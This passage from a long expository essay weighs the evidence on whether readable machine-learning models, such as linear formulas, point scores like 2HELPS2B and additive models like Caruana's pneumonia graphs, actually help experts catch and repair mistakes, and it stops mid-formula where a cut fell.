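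A defender of white-box models can also object that participants could give a different price for one apartment but could not repair the formula, which is where a readable model should help most. Suppose an estate agent limits the number of bathrooms the formula counts to the number of bedrooms, with a minimum of one. The predicted price of the three-bathroom apartment drops from $1,516,000 to $816,000. The prediction for the real apartment with two bathrooms drops from $1,190,000 to $840,000, which cuts the error from $541,000 to $191,000. The predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test stay the same. The agent can write this repair in one sentence because she can see how the formula uses the number of bathrooms.

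*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) supports the defenders, arguing that interpretability can help professionals such as doctors decide when to trust a model and when to override it. One example is a 2025 system by Prenosil and others that combines the language model GPT-4 with rule-based expert systems to extract clinical data. Its transparency reportedly let radiologists use it confidently while keeping oversight. But their confidence doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. In the first apartment experiment, people with the short formula were also more confident in the model.

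Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, came closer to testing the objection about expertise. They recruited 168 people who worked in primary or secondary education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education workers saw models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year of school, which a school could use to assign extra tutoring. The real estate workers saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, which could help tax assessors decide which houses to inspect.

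Each person used one white-box model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one black box, a random forest that was too complex to follow. Every model came with a ranking of its inputs by overall importance, and the white-box models also came with their tree diagram or formula. For the black box, some people saw only the ranking, while others also saw a chart from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction.

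Bell and colleagues asked people to predict each model's output for one student or house and to name the input that mattered most overall. In both fields, they found no significant difference between white-box and black-box models on either task.

Some models of the same kind differed greatly, which the overall comparisons don't show. In housing, people who worked in real estate predicted the output significantly better with the decision tree than with the linear formula or the black box without a chart. The tree's advantage over the unexplained black box supports the defenders of white-box models, but people did about as well with the black box as with the tree when the black box came with a SHAP chart.

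The tree did worst when people had to name the most important input. Of the 76 people who answered about the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. With the linear formula, 71 out of 84 chose the grade. Bell and colleagues found that many people picked the input in the tree's first question, or one from the end of a branch, even though another input ranked higher. An input that appears in several later questions can matter more in total than the one in the first question. Some people may also have misread the task and named the input that mattered most for the single student or house they were shown.

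People in both fields rated the white-box models as more confusing than the black boxes, and in housing they also felt they understood them less well. The paper's discussion reports no difference on any of the four measures, but its statistical tables show these two differences. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information confused people, which fits the poor results with eight visible weights.

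So working in the relevant field did not give white-box models a general advantage. This is only moderate evidence against the defenders, because one yes-or-no prediction per model is a very coarse test and may not measure whether people can read the model. A teacher who learns that first-year grades matter most can guess that the model will predict failure for a student with bad grades, without looking at a tree or a formula. Also, people who work in real estate are not necessarily skilled at valuing houses.

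The study doesn't address the objection about repair, because nobody in it had to find a mistake, make a decision or change a model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to the situation the defenders have in mind. Its participants included doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who diagnosed skin diseases with a model as a second opinion and could intervene in the model's reasoning. But both groups of experts could intervene, so comparing them cannot show how much intervening helped.

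## Logistic regression and medical point scores: what a weight tells an expert

An apartment-price formula gives an amount of money, so its weights are easy to put into words: one more square foot adds $1,000. Doctors and lenders more often want to know the risk of an event, such as a seizure or an unpaid loan. A plain weighted sum suits this badly because nothing keeps it between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression, the usual white-box model for yes-or-no outcomes, first adds up the weighted inputs in the same way:

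s = constant + weight 1 × input 1 + weight 2 × input 2 + …

It then turns the sum into a risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

The number e is about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a risk of 50%. The risk approaches 100% as the sum grows and 0% as it falls, but never reaches either.

### From weights to odds to risks

The weights act on the odds of the event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 10% means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The sum s is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding to s multiplies the odds. If an input has a weight of 0.7, raising it by one unit multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.7</sup>, which is about 2.

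| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% |

A doctor has no good way to explain this weight to a colleague in one sentence. It doubles the odds for every patient, but most people think about risks as percentages, and the change in percentage depends on where the patient starts. The weight raises a risk of 1% to about 2%, 10% to about 18%, and 50% to about 67%.

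Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example in which the same weight has different consequences for two people. A model labels anyone with a risk of 50% or more as high-risk. Alice's risk is 10% and Bob's is 25%. Both learn that one input has a weight of 1.61, which means that raising it by one unit multiplies the odds by 5. That increase would take Alice's risk to 36% and Bob's to 63%, so only Bob would become high-risk. To work this out, they have to convert their risks to odds, multiply by 5 and convert back.

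Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve with three straight lines: one flat at 0%, one rising steadily, and one flat at 100%. They call the result a linearised additive model:

risk = 0.5 + s ÷ 5.2, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The figure 5.2 comes from finding the straight lines that stay closest to the original curve. Nobody has to retrain the model, and each weight divided by 5.2 is now a change in risk. The weight of 1.61 adds 31 percentage points for Alice and for Bob. Adding that to their original risks gives 41% and 56%, so the labels come out the same. (Strictly, the new formula would also start them at slightly different risks, 8% and 29%, and take them to 39% and 60%.)

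### Testing people who build models

To find out whether this helps readers, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JPMorgan. They analysed the answers of the 36 people who got through the practice questions and answered enough of the rest.

Each of the six test problems showed two models, labelled only A and B. Model B was a logistic regression with two inputs, and model A was its linearised version. Participants saw the weights, the inputs for one case and both outputs. One input then changed, and they had to say whether each output would go up or down and choose roughly how much it would change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know".

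In one problem, the second input rises by 1.694. Its weight in the linearised model is 0.118, so the answer is their product, 0.20. In the logistic model the weight is 0.614, and the same multiplication gives 1.04, which is not close to any of the options. A reader has to convert the starting risk of 0.088 into odds, multiply by e<sup>1.04</sup>, convert the result back to a risk of about 0.21, and subtract the starting risk. This gives an increase of 0.13, so the best option is 0.1.

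Most people could tell the direction of the change for both models, since the sign of the weight shows it. The linearised version had a small advantage, between 3 and 16 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the size of the change, the advantage was between 23 and 50 points. People mostly judged the size correctly with the linearised models but rarely with the logistic ones, where their most common answer was "don't know". Even so, the largest group said at the end that neither model was easier to use, and only one person chose the logistic model.

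The sign of a logistic weight seems easy to read, but its size is hard to interpret even for people who build such models professionally. The study's design may have added to the difficulty, because participants were not told that model B was a logistic regression and were encouraged to trust their intuition. Someone who knows the formula and has a calculator can work out every answer, but a loan officer who has never heard of log-odds would probably do no better than the bank's researchers. The inputs also had no names or subject matter, so the study measured only simulation. The apartment-price experiments showed that people can simulate a formula well and still miss its mistakes.

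On public data about loans and bankruptcies, the linearised model ranked cases almost as well as the original. Dervovic and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Linearising lowered the AUC by at most about 0.003.

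The new formula distorts risks more at the extremes, turning any risk below 7% into 0% and any risk above 93% into 100%. With more flexible models, which use curves in place of weights, about 80% of the predictions on one large set of loan data became either 0% or 100%. That may be tolerable when a bank only wants to know who is above a cut-off, but a doctor who reads 0% may send home a patient whose real risk is 5%.

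### Points that doctors add in their heads

Point scores, an older method in medicine, let doctors avoid working with odds. The doctor adds a few whole numbers and looks up the total in a table of risks. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, use the stroke score CHADS<sub>2</sub> as their example. A patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The stroke risk is 1.9% for a total of 0 and 18.2% for a total of 6.

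A panel of experts chose the inputs and points for CHADS<sub>2</sub>, and data supplied only the risks. Other designers fit a logistic regression and round its weights, which can badly distort their relative sizes. If the fitted weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, the first three findings together count as much as the fourth, but after rounding they are worth 0 points and the fourth is worth 1. Multiplying all the weights by 5 before rounding keeps the proportions but gives points of 2 and 6, which are harder to add at a bedside.

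Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, doesn't leave rounding to the end. It treats the wish for a short score with small whole numbers as part of the problem and looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

average penalty + C × number of inputs used

The penalty for one patient is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. If the score gave a patient an 88% risk of a seizure and she had one, the penalty is 0.13. If it gave her a 5% risk, the penalty is 3.0, so confident mistakes get large penalties. C is an extra penalty that the designer sets for each input, and adding an input is worthwhile only if it lowers the average penalty per patient by more than C.

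The designer also lists the allowed weights, for instance only whole numbers from −5 to 5, and can add other conditions, such as using at most three age thresholds. Doctors can therefore help decide the model's form before training begins.

Requiring whole-number weights makes the search hard. Picking 6 inputs out of 24 and giving each a nonzero whole number between −10 and 10 allows more than 8 trillion scores. RiskSLIM approximates the penalty with flat surfaces that lie on or below it. These surfaces are quick to calculate and give a lower limit on the penalty for any score in a given group. When that limit is higher than the penalty of the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group without checking its members. It adds more surfaces during the search, which tightens the limits.

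If the search finishes, the program can prove that no permitted score fits the training data better. If the score still performs badly, the designer knows that the limits on its form were too strict for the available data and inputs, and that a better search would not have helped. The proof does not show how well the score will work for patients outside the data.

### One patient's seizure risk

Struck, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a seizure risk score called 2HELPS2B (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017). Some seriously ill patients have seizures that show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording takes a lot of staff and equipment, so hospitals want to know which patients need it most. The researchers limited the score to six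 inputs with whole-number weights from −10 to 10, and trained it on 5,427 recordings from three hospitals.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
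| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A hypothetical patient had a seizure ten years ago and is now confused after an operation. His EEG shows discharges on the left side that repeat 2.5 times a second, and nothing else unusual. He gets 1 point for the old seizure, 1 for the one-sided discharges and 1 for their speed. His total of 3 points means a 50% risk. If brief rhythmic bursts appear later, his total rises to 5 and his risk to 88%.

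The published risks fit the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>3 − score</sup>), so 2HELPS2B is a logistic regression in which every point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The first point adds 7 percentage points to the risk, and the third adds 23. The doctor doesn't need to know any of this because the table lists the risk for each score. The linearised formula would also have been easy to use, but it would have given a risk of 0% instead of 5% at a score of 0.

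Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tried the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Score | Predicted risk | Patients with seizures, original data | Patients with seizures, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
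| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

The predictions matched the outcomes well except for patients with 2 points, who had seizures more often than predicted, by the same amount in both groups. Anyone can see this error in the table, and a hospital could correct it by printing 34% instead of 27%, which is easier than repairing most models.

Struck and colleagues also use the score to recommend how long to record: one hour if the score is 0, 12 hours if it is 1, and at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more.

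On the original data, 2HELPS2B was less accurate than ordinary logistic regression with no limit on size and no requirement that weights be whole numbers. The ordinary model used 21 inputs and had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. Its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.0% on average, compared with 2.7%. When the researchers held the ordinary method to the same limits as RiskSLIM, it ranked patients equally well (0.821), but its risks were off by 8.9%. The main benefit of RiskSLIM was therefore more accurate risk percentages, which matter if doctors are going to act on them.

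None of these figures measures comprehension. Ustun and Rudin write that decision-makers often find point scores easy to use and understand. The wide use of such scores in medicine is consistent with this, but it doesn't test whether readers understand them. The people who entered the EEG findings for 2HELPS2B first had to take a course on the terminology and pass an examination. An EEG specialist sees the score as a short list of familiar signs, while a ward doctor may see only a total with a percentage beside it. Struck and colleagues expected the single number to improve communication between the two.

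A readable score also may not work in other hospitals. Another group fitted a logistic regression to patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and turned it into points for the risk of seizures. Doctors could add up these points as easily as those of 2HELPS2B. But *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* tested the basic version on European patients and found an AUC of only 0.62.

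### Rudin's case for constraints

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop RiskSLIM and 2HELPS2B, made the best-known argument for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She holds that interpretability has no general definition, and that an interpretable model obeys limits on its form that make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A bedside score may be limited to six inputs and small whole numbers. Another model may have to obey a law of physics, or never predict a lower risk as a certain input rises. Where a decision can seriously harm someone, she argues, people should choose limits that suit the domain and use a model that meets them, instead of using a black box and explaining it afterwards.

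This position is stronger than the claim that white-box models resemble human language, because it doesn't depend on any resemblance. A physical constraint, for example, can be valuable even if no expert would put it into a sentence. Rudin does cite the limits of human memory as a reason to keep models small, but only for some kinds of data.

Rudin calls it a myth that limits on a model must reduce its accuracy. She writes that complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data come as a table of meaningful inputs. She cites a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial score.

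She also argues that reading a model can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data. This is her account of her own project, not a controlled comparison, but it describes a benefit that a test on fixed data would not measure.

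A judge who has information the model doesn't use can combine it with the score only if she knows which factors the score already includes. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Typing errors are also more likely when a model has more inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 6% for a score with six inputs.

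The 2HELPS2B results mostly support her. A rival model was slightly more accurate, but it was also linear, so 2HELPS2B lost accuracy because of the limits on its size and the restriction to whole numbers. Her position is weaker on who decides that a model is "useful to someone". Designers usually decide, and the experiments with readers suggest that they can get it wrong. In those experiments, visible weights looked helpful but made people worse at catching a bad price.

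### A large weight on an irrelevant input

Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2014. An expert can follow every step of a linear model and still learn something false from its weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest example. One measurement is the signal plus some noise, and a second measurement is the noise alone:

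first = signal + noise

second = noise

If one measurement is the signal plus noise and a second is the noise alone, the best formula for the signal is the first minus the second, with weights of 1 and −1. For example, if the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the measurements are 8 and 5, and the formula gives 3. The second measurement contains no information about the signal and only helps to remove the noise from the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Because the weights are equally large, a reader would think that both measurements matter equally and that the second counts against the signal.

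*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical case, in which a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 13 |
| Men | 14 | 17 |

Suppose that the disease is equally common in both sexes and that the four groups are the same size. No cut-off on the marker alone can classify more than 75% of people correctly, because a healthy man has a higher level than an ill woman. A model that subtracts 4 from the level for men and then diagnoses anyone above 11.5 is always right. Its weight for being male is −4, and a doctor who reads weights as influences will wrongly conclude that being male protects against the disease.

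She may then do worse and delete the sex term as a mistake, because she knows the disease is equally common in men and women. Without that term, the model would diagnose every healthy man with the disease. In the earlier examples, an expert's objection to a strange condition was a useful check on the model. Here, acting on the objection would ruin a perfect model, even though the objection rests on a true belief.

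The 2021 paper concludes that such examples refute the common view, for which it cites Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes a little too far, because Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and the weight of −4 describes the model correctly. It also correctly implies that if a man and a woman have the same marker level, the man is less likely to be ill. A doctor who knows that men normally have higher levels would probably see immediately why the model subtracts 4 for men.

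But that reading requires her to hold the other inputs fixed in her mind, which people easily forget to do. This is manageable with two inputs, but not in brain research, where a model may have thousands and nobody knows all the sources of noise. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* describes how researchers commonly take a positive weight to mean that a spot in the brain is more active during one task than another, and the size of the weight to show how important the spot is. But a spot can also get a large weight merely because it picks up the same noise as its neighbour.

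### Haufe's remedy and later work

Haufe and colleagues distinguished between two directions of modelling. A backward model calculates the outcome from the measurements, as a diagnosis does. A forward model describes how the outcome shows up in the measurements, which is usually what a scientist wants to know. They proposed a way to convert the weights of the first into the numbers of the second. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) sets out, the number for each input is its covariance with the model's output:

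pattern for an input = Cov(input, model output)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it is 0 when they are unrelated. In the example with the blood marker, the model's output depends only on whether the patient is ill. Illness is equally common in men and women, so the covariance between sex and the output is 0, which replaces the misleading −4. The marker rises with the output, so its covariance is positive.

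Brain researchers have adopted the conversion. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age from brain connections, and warns that interpreting the raw weights biologically can be "severely misleading". *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* also applies it, but keeps only the size of each number, because arbitrary choices, such as how the two classes are labelled, can still affect the sign.

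The remedy has a drawback for anyone who values white-box models because they can read exactly what determines the output. Nobody can calculate a diagnosis from the pattern, which leaves out sex. The expert now needs the weights to work out what the model will predict and the pattern to learn what is associated with its predictions. The pattern can also mislead in the opposite way. If the hospital records a second marker that rises with the first, and the model gives it a weight of 0, the marker's value in the pattern may still be large, and a reader could think that the model uses it.

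The same problem affects explanations of black-box models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular explanation methods that attribute importance to suppressors. Several of them return a linear model's weights when applied to it. The 2023 paper found the same fault in permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input among the cases and records how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling the patients' sex would spoil the subtraction and produce many wrong diagnoses, so sex would look important. It is important to the model, but it would again be a mistake to read that as a fact about the disease. The 2025 paper extends the search for better explanations to non-linear models, which have no single list of weights to convert.

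An expert can check a small model for suppressors by comparing each weight with how that input alone relates to the outcome. Struck and colleagues published this comparison for five of the six findings in 2HELPS2B, and in both sets of patients each finding was associated with more seizures, as its points imply. In the example with the blood marker, the same check would expose the sex term, since illness is equally common in men and women. The doctor could then replace the two inputs with a single one, how far the marker is above the normal level for the patient's sex. The model would make the same diagnoses, and she would interpret its only weight correctly.

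## A pneumonia risk model made of curves that doctors could check

Comparing each weight with how its input alone relates to the outcome can expose a suppressor, but it would have missed a well-known mistake in medical machine learning. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had treated them so well. The rules and the weights therefore both wrongly indicated that asthma protects people with pneumonia from dying.

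### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

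The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another program in the project had learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the care that had kept their risk low.

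The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they set the networks aside because they didn't know what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

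Anyone can also test a network by comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. That check would probably have exposed the asthma problem, and a few dozen inputs are few enough to test this way. But a network can combine inputs freely, so it might predict a lower risk only for young asthmatics with a high fever, and a tester who averaged over all patients could miss that.

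### A curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model. An additive model replaces each weight of a logistic regression with a curve, so the score for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb:

s = baseline + f<sub>1</sub>(input 1) + f<sub>2</sub>(input 2) + …

The model converts the sum into a risk using the same formula as logistic regression. To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the curve's score on the vertical axis. A score above zero raises the risk and a score below zero lowers it.

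Separate curves cannot express that an input matters more for some patients than for others. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore proposed adding a small number of terms that each depend on two inputs:

s = baseline + all the curves + f<sub>1,2</sub>(input 1, input 2) + …

A pair term appears as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the score. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients, probably because they have had the disease since childhood. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age.

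The training program builds the curves from many small decision trees. It then ranks the possible pairs of variables by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best ones. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and used the variation between the results to draw error bars on each curve.

Their data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% died. Each patient had 46 inputs, from age and medical history to blood tests and findings on a chest X-ray. The finished model had 46 graphs for single inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. These are the results on the 4,352 patients whom the researchers had kept out of training:

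| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, which adds up many small trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the most readable of the flexible models was no less accurate than the others. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues say that those of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them about level with the additive model.

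The curves also did better than categories that experts had chosen. For the original study, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges, such as 69 to 72 and 73 to 75, and had done the same for the other measurements. These ranges are closer than exact values to how a doctor talks about patients, but when Caruana and colleagues trained their model on them instead, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

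### One patient's score

For an 82-year-old with pneumonia and a temperature of 41.6 °C, the age curve gives 0.20. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least a full point. We'll count it as 1.0 and assume that all the other curves and pairs cancel out.

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Temperature 41.6 °C | +1.0 |
| Everything else | 0 |
| Total | −0.997 |

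The baseline alone corresponds to a risk of 10%, and the total of −0.997 corresponds to 27%. For a patient aged 45, the age curve would give −0.27 instead, and the risk would be 19%.

Suppose the patient also has asthma, and the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure). The total falls to −1.297 and the risk to 21%. A hospital that admitted only patients with a risk above 25% would send this patient home but admit an 82-year-old who was identical except for not having asthma.

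Caruana and colleagues drew a graph even for yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, where a single number would do. They found it awkward for readers to switch between graphs and equations, and some users are less comfortable with numbers. A higher point on the graph means more risk. Doctors read graphs of temperature and blood pressure in their daily work, so the format is familiar to them. But a curve doesn't resemble a sentence or a spoken argument, so the appeal of these models can't come from sentence form.

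### What the graphs left to medical knowledge

The model had learned the same asthma pattern as earlier models. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the researchers of the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had lower risks because they get more treatment and get it earlier. They recommended investigating before removing or changing the two graphs.

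A graph cannot show whether a disease protects people or gets them better care, because both lead to fewer deaths. The model made the pattern visible, but people needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to explain it.

Reading some of the other graphs required knowing how hospitals keep records. The curve for heart rate was high for very slow and very fast hearts and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients with recorded heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently treated these rates as normal and entered 0, as they did for 91% of patients. The flat stretch is therefore not evidence that 45 and 115 beats a minute are equally safe.

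The readers were less sure about age. The risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity and health insurance, and that doctors might treat people over 85 differently. They added that the second jump could be an accident of training. The experiments with learned rules showed that plausibility is poor evidence, and Caruana and colleagues proposed training on another sample of patients to see whether the jump came back.

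The second case study used a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, but the terms for a single patient can be sorted by how much each adds to the score. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, including etoposide, doxorubicin and dexamethasone. A cancer specialist would recognise aggressive chemotherapy for a disease that may not be responding, but a reader who didn't know the drugs would not be able to interpret the list.

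### Repairing the asthma graph

An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. For the 82-year-old, deleting it would bring the risk back to about 27%, and changing the asthma score from −0.3 to +0.3 would give 33%. Deleting a graph leaves the average score unchanged, because the program centres every graph so that its scores average zero over the training patients. The other graphs stay as they were.

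Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is riskier. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the graphs of other inputs that correlate with it. Wheezing is also one of the 46 inputs, and a retrained model could learn from it some of what the original had learned from asthma. The dangerous pattern would then remain in the graph for wheezing, where a doctor is less likely to question it.

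With either repair, the expert has to look outside the data to decide how high the new score should be, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment. She can't use test accuracy to choose the score either, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. A correctly repaired model would probably predict their deaths less well than the faulty one.

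Whether the graph is wrong also depends on what the hospital uses it for. The low score for asthma is right for estimating how many patients will die under the usual care, but it becomes dangerous when the hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

Caruana (2017) generalized the lesson in a talk, saying that a human expert "MUST be able to understand and edit" a medical model before anyone uses it. But he and his colleagues had read the pneumonia graphs themselves, and their paper does not test whether other doctors could.

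### Twelve doctors read eight graphs

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues gave that task to twelve doctors in the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster, Germany. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents, still in specialist training. A ten-minute video explained the model and the graphs.

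The model predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using the average and variability of 17 measurements over their first 48 hours. The researchers chose eight of its 68 graphs, four with one input and four heat maps. Half of the eight agreed with medical knowledge and the other half contradicted it.

| Task | All doctors | Scientific background | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
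| Reading values off a graph | 91% correct | 89% | 100% | 84% |
| Judging statements about a graph (yes or no) | 83% correct | 82% | 89% | 78% |

One of the statements was that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk of death than a rate of 30. Guessing would get 50% of such questions right, so the doctors understood most of what they saw. Most errors in reading values came from rounding or from reading an adjacent value. The doctors did about equally well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge, so familiarity with the conclusion doesn't seem to explain their success.

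They still got about one statement in six wrong, although they typically said they felt "certain" of understanding the graph. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability. The residents typically described themselves as slightly uncertain.

The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would keep each graph in the model, the question closest to what happened with asthma. The doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.01. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, some doctors kept nearly every graph and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched their medical knowledge.

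The doctors may have disagreed because they judged the same oddities differently, not because some of them overlooked the errors. The question also asked only about predicting deaths in hospital, and a graph that reflects good treatment can be right for that purpose. But a hospital that relies on experts to remove dangerous graphs has to decide first what makes a graph dangerous, and would probably do better with a panel than a single doctor.

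The doctors complained about weak colours in the heat maps, risks that rose and fell with small changes in an input, and strange scores at extreme values. Some of these problems were avoidable, because the researchers had left out error bars and charts of how many patients had each value to keep things simple. Both would have helped doctors recognise a spike based on only a few patients.

Keeping the number of graphs manageable also reduced accuracy. The model in the test used 34 inputs and had an AUC of 0.850, while an additive model with 714 inputs reached 0.872, matching the best neural network on the same task. This qualifies Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate, since the additive form did not reduce accuracy here, but making the model small enough to review did.

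The study did not include a point score or a black box with explanations for comparison, so it does not show that additive models are easier to read than the alternatives. The doctors also did not have to explain why a graph looked as it did, or redraw one.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a doctor who reads every graph correctly has seen only one of many possible models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used different programs to train additive models on ten datasets. On the pneumonia data, four of the programs produced models with AUCs between 0.850 and 0.853, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another.

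Models that predicted about equally well could still have very different graphs. Three programs used public data on 6,172 defendants in Florida to build models that predicted who would offend again. One program improved the curves in turn, a little at a time, and its model showed a clear effect of race (AUC 0.743). A variant that always improved the most useful curve next showed almost no effect (AUC 0.745). A third program, which draws smooth curves, showed a strong effect (AUC 0.743).

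The variant's predictions could still be racially biased even though its graph for race is flat, because other inputs that correlate with race can take over the effect of race, just as wheezing could take over the effect of asthma. An auditor who saw only this variant might approve it because of the flat graph.

Smooth curves are easier to read, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists smoothness and having few curves among the conditions for interpretability. But smoothing can remove oddities that an expert should see. In one set of intensive care data, somebody had replaced missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Staff usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. Models built from trees showed the drop, but the smooth model spread it over the surrounding values and underestimated the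 risk of patients who really had those values.

The same data showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to doctors, who probably start stronger treatment at such round numbers. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for asthma, and it may well be true. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that followed a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop near 175 and a jump at 225. So an expert who explains every jump will sometimes give a medical reason for one that the training program created.

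Chang and colleagues recommend the tree-based programs overall. Several of them, including Caruana, had helped develop such programs, but they still published this result, which counts against those programs.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why the data may not settle what the curves look like. Only the total affects the predictions, so anyone can add a constant Δ to one curve and subtract it from another:

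f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> = (f<sub>1</sub> + Δ) + (f<sub>2</sub> − Δ)

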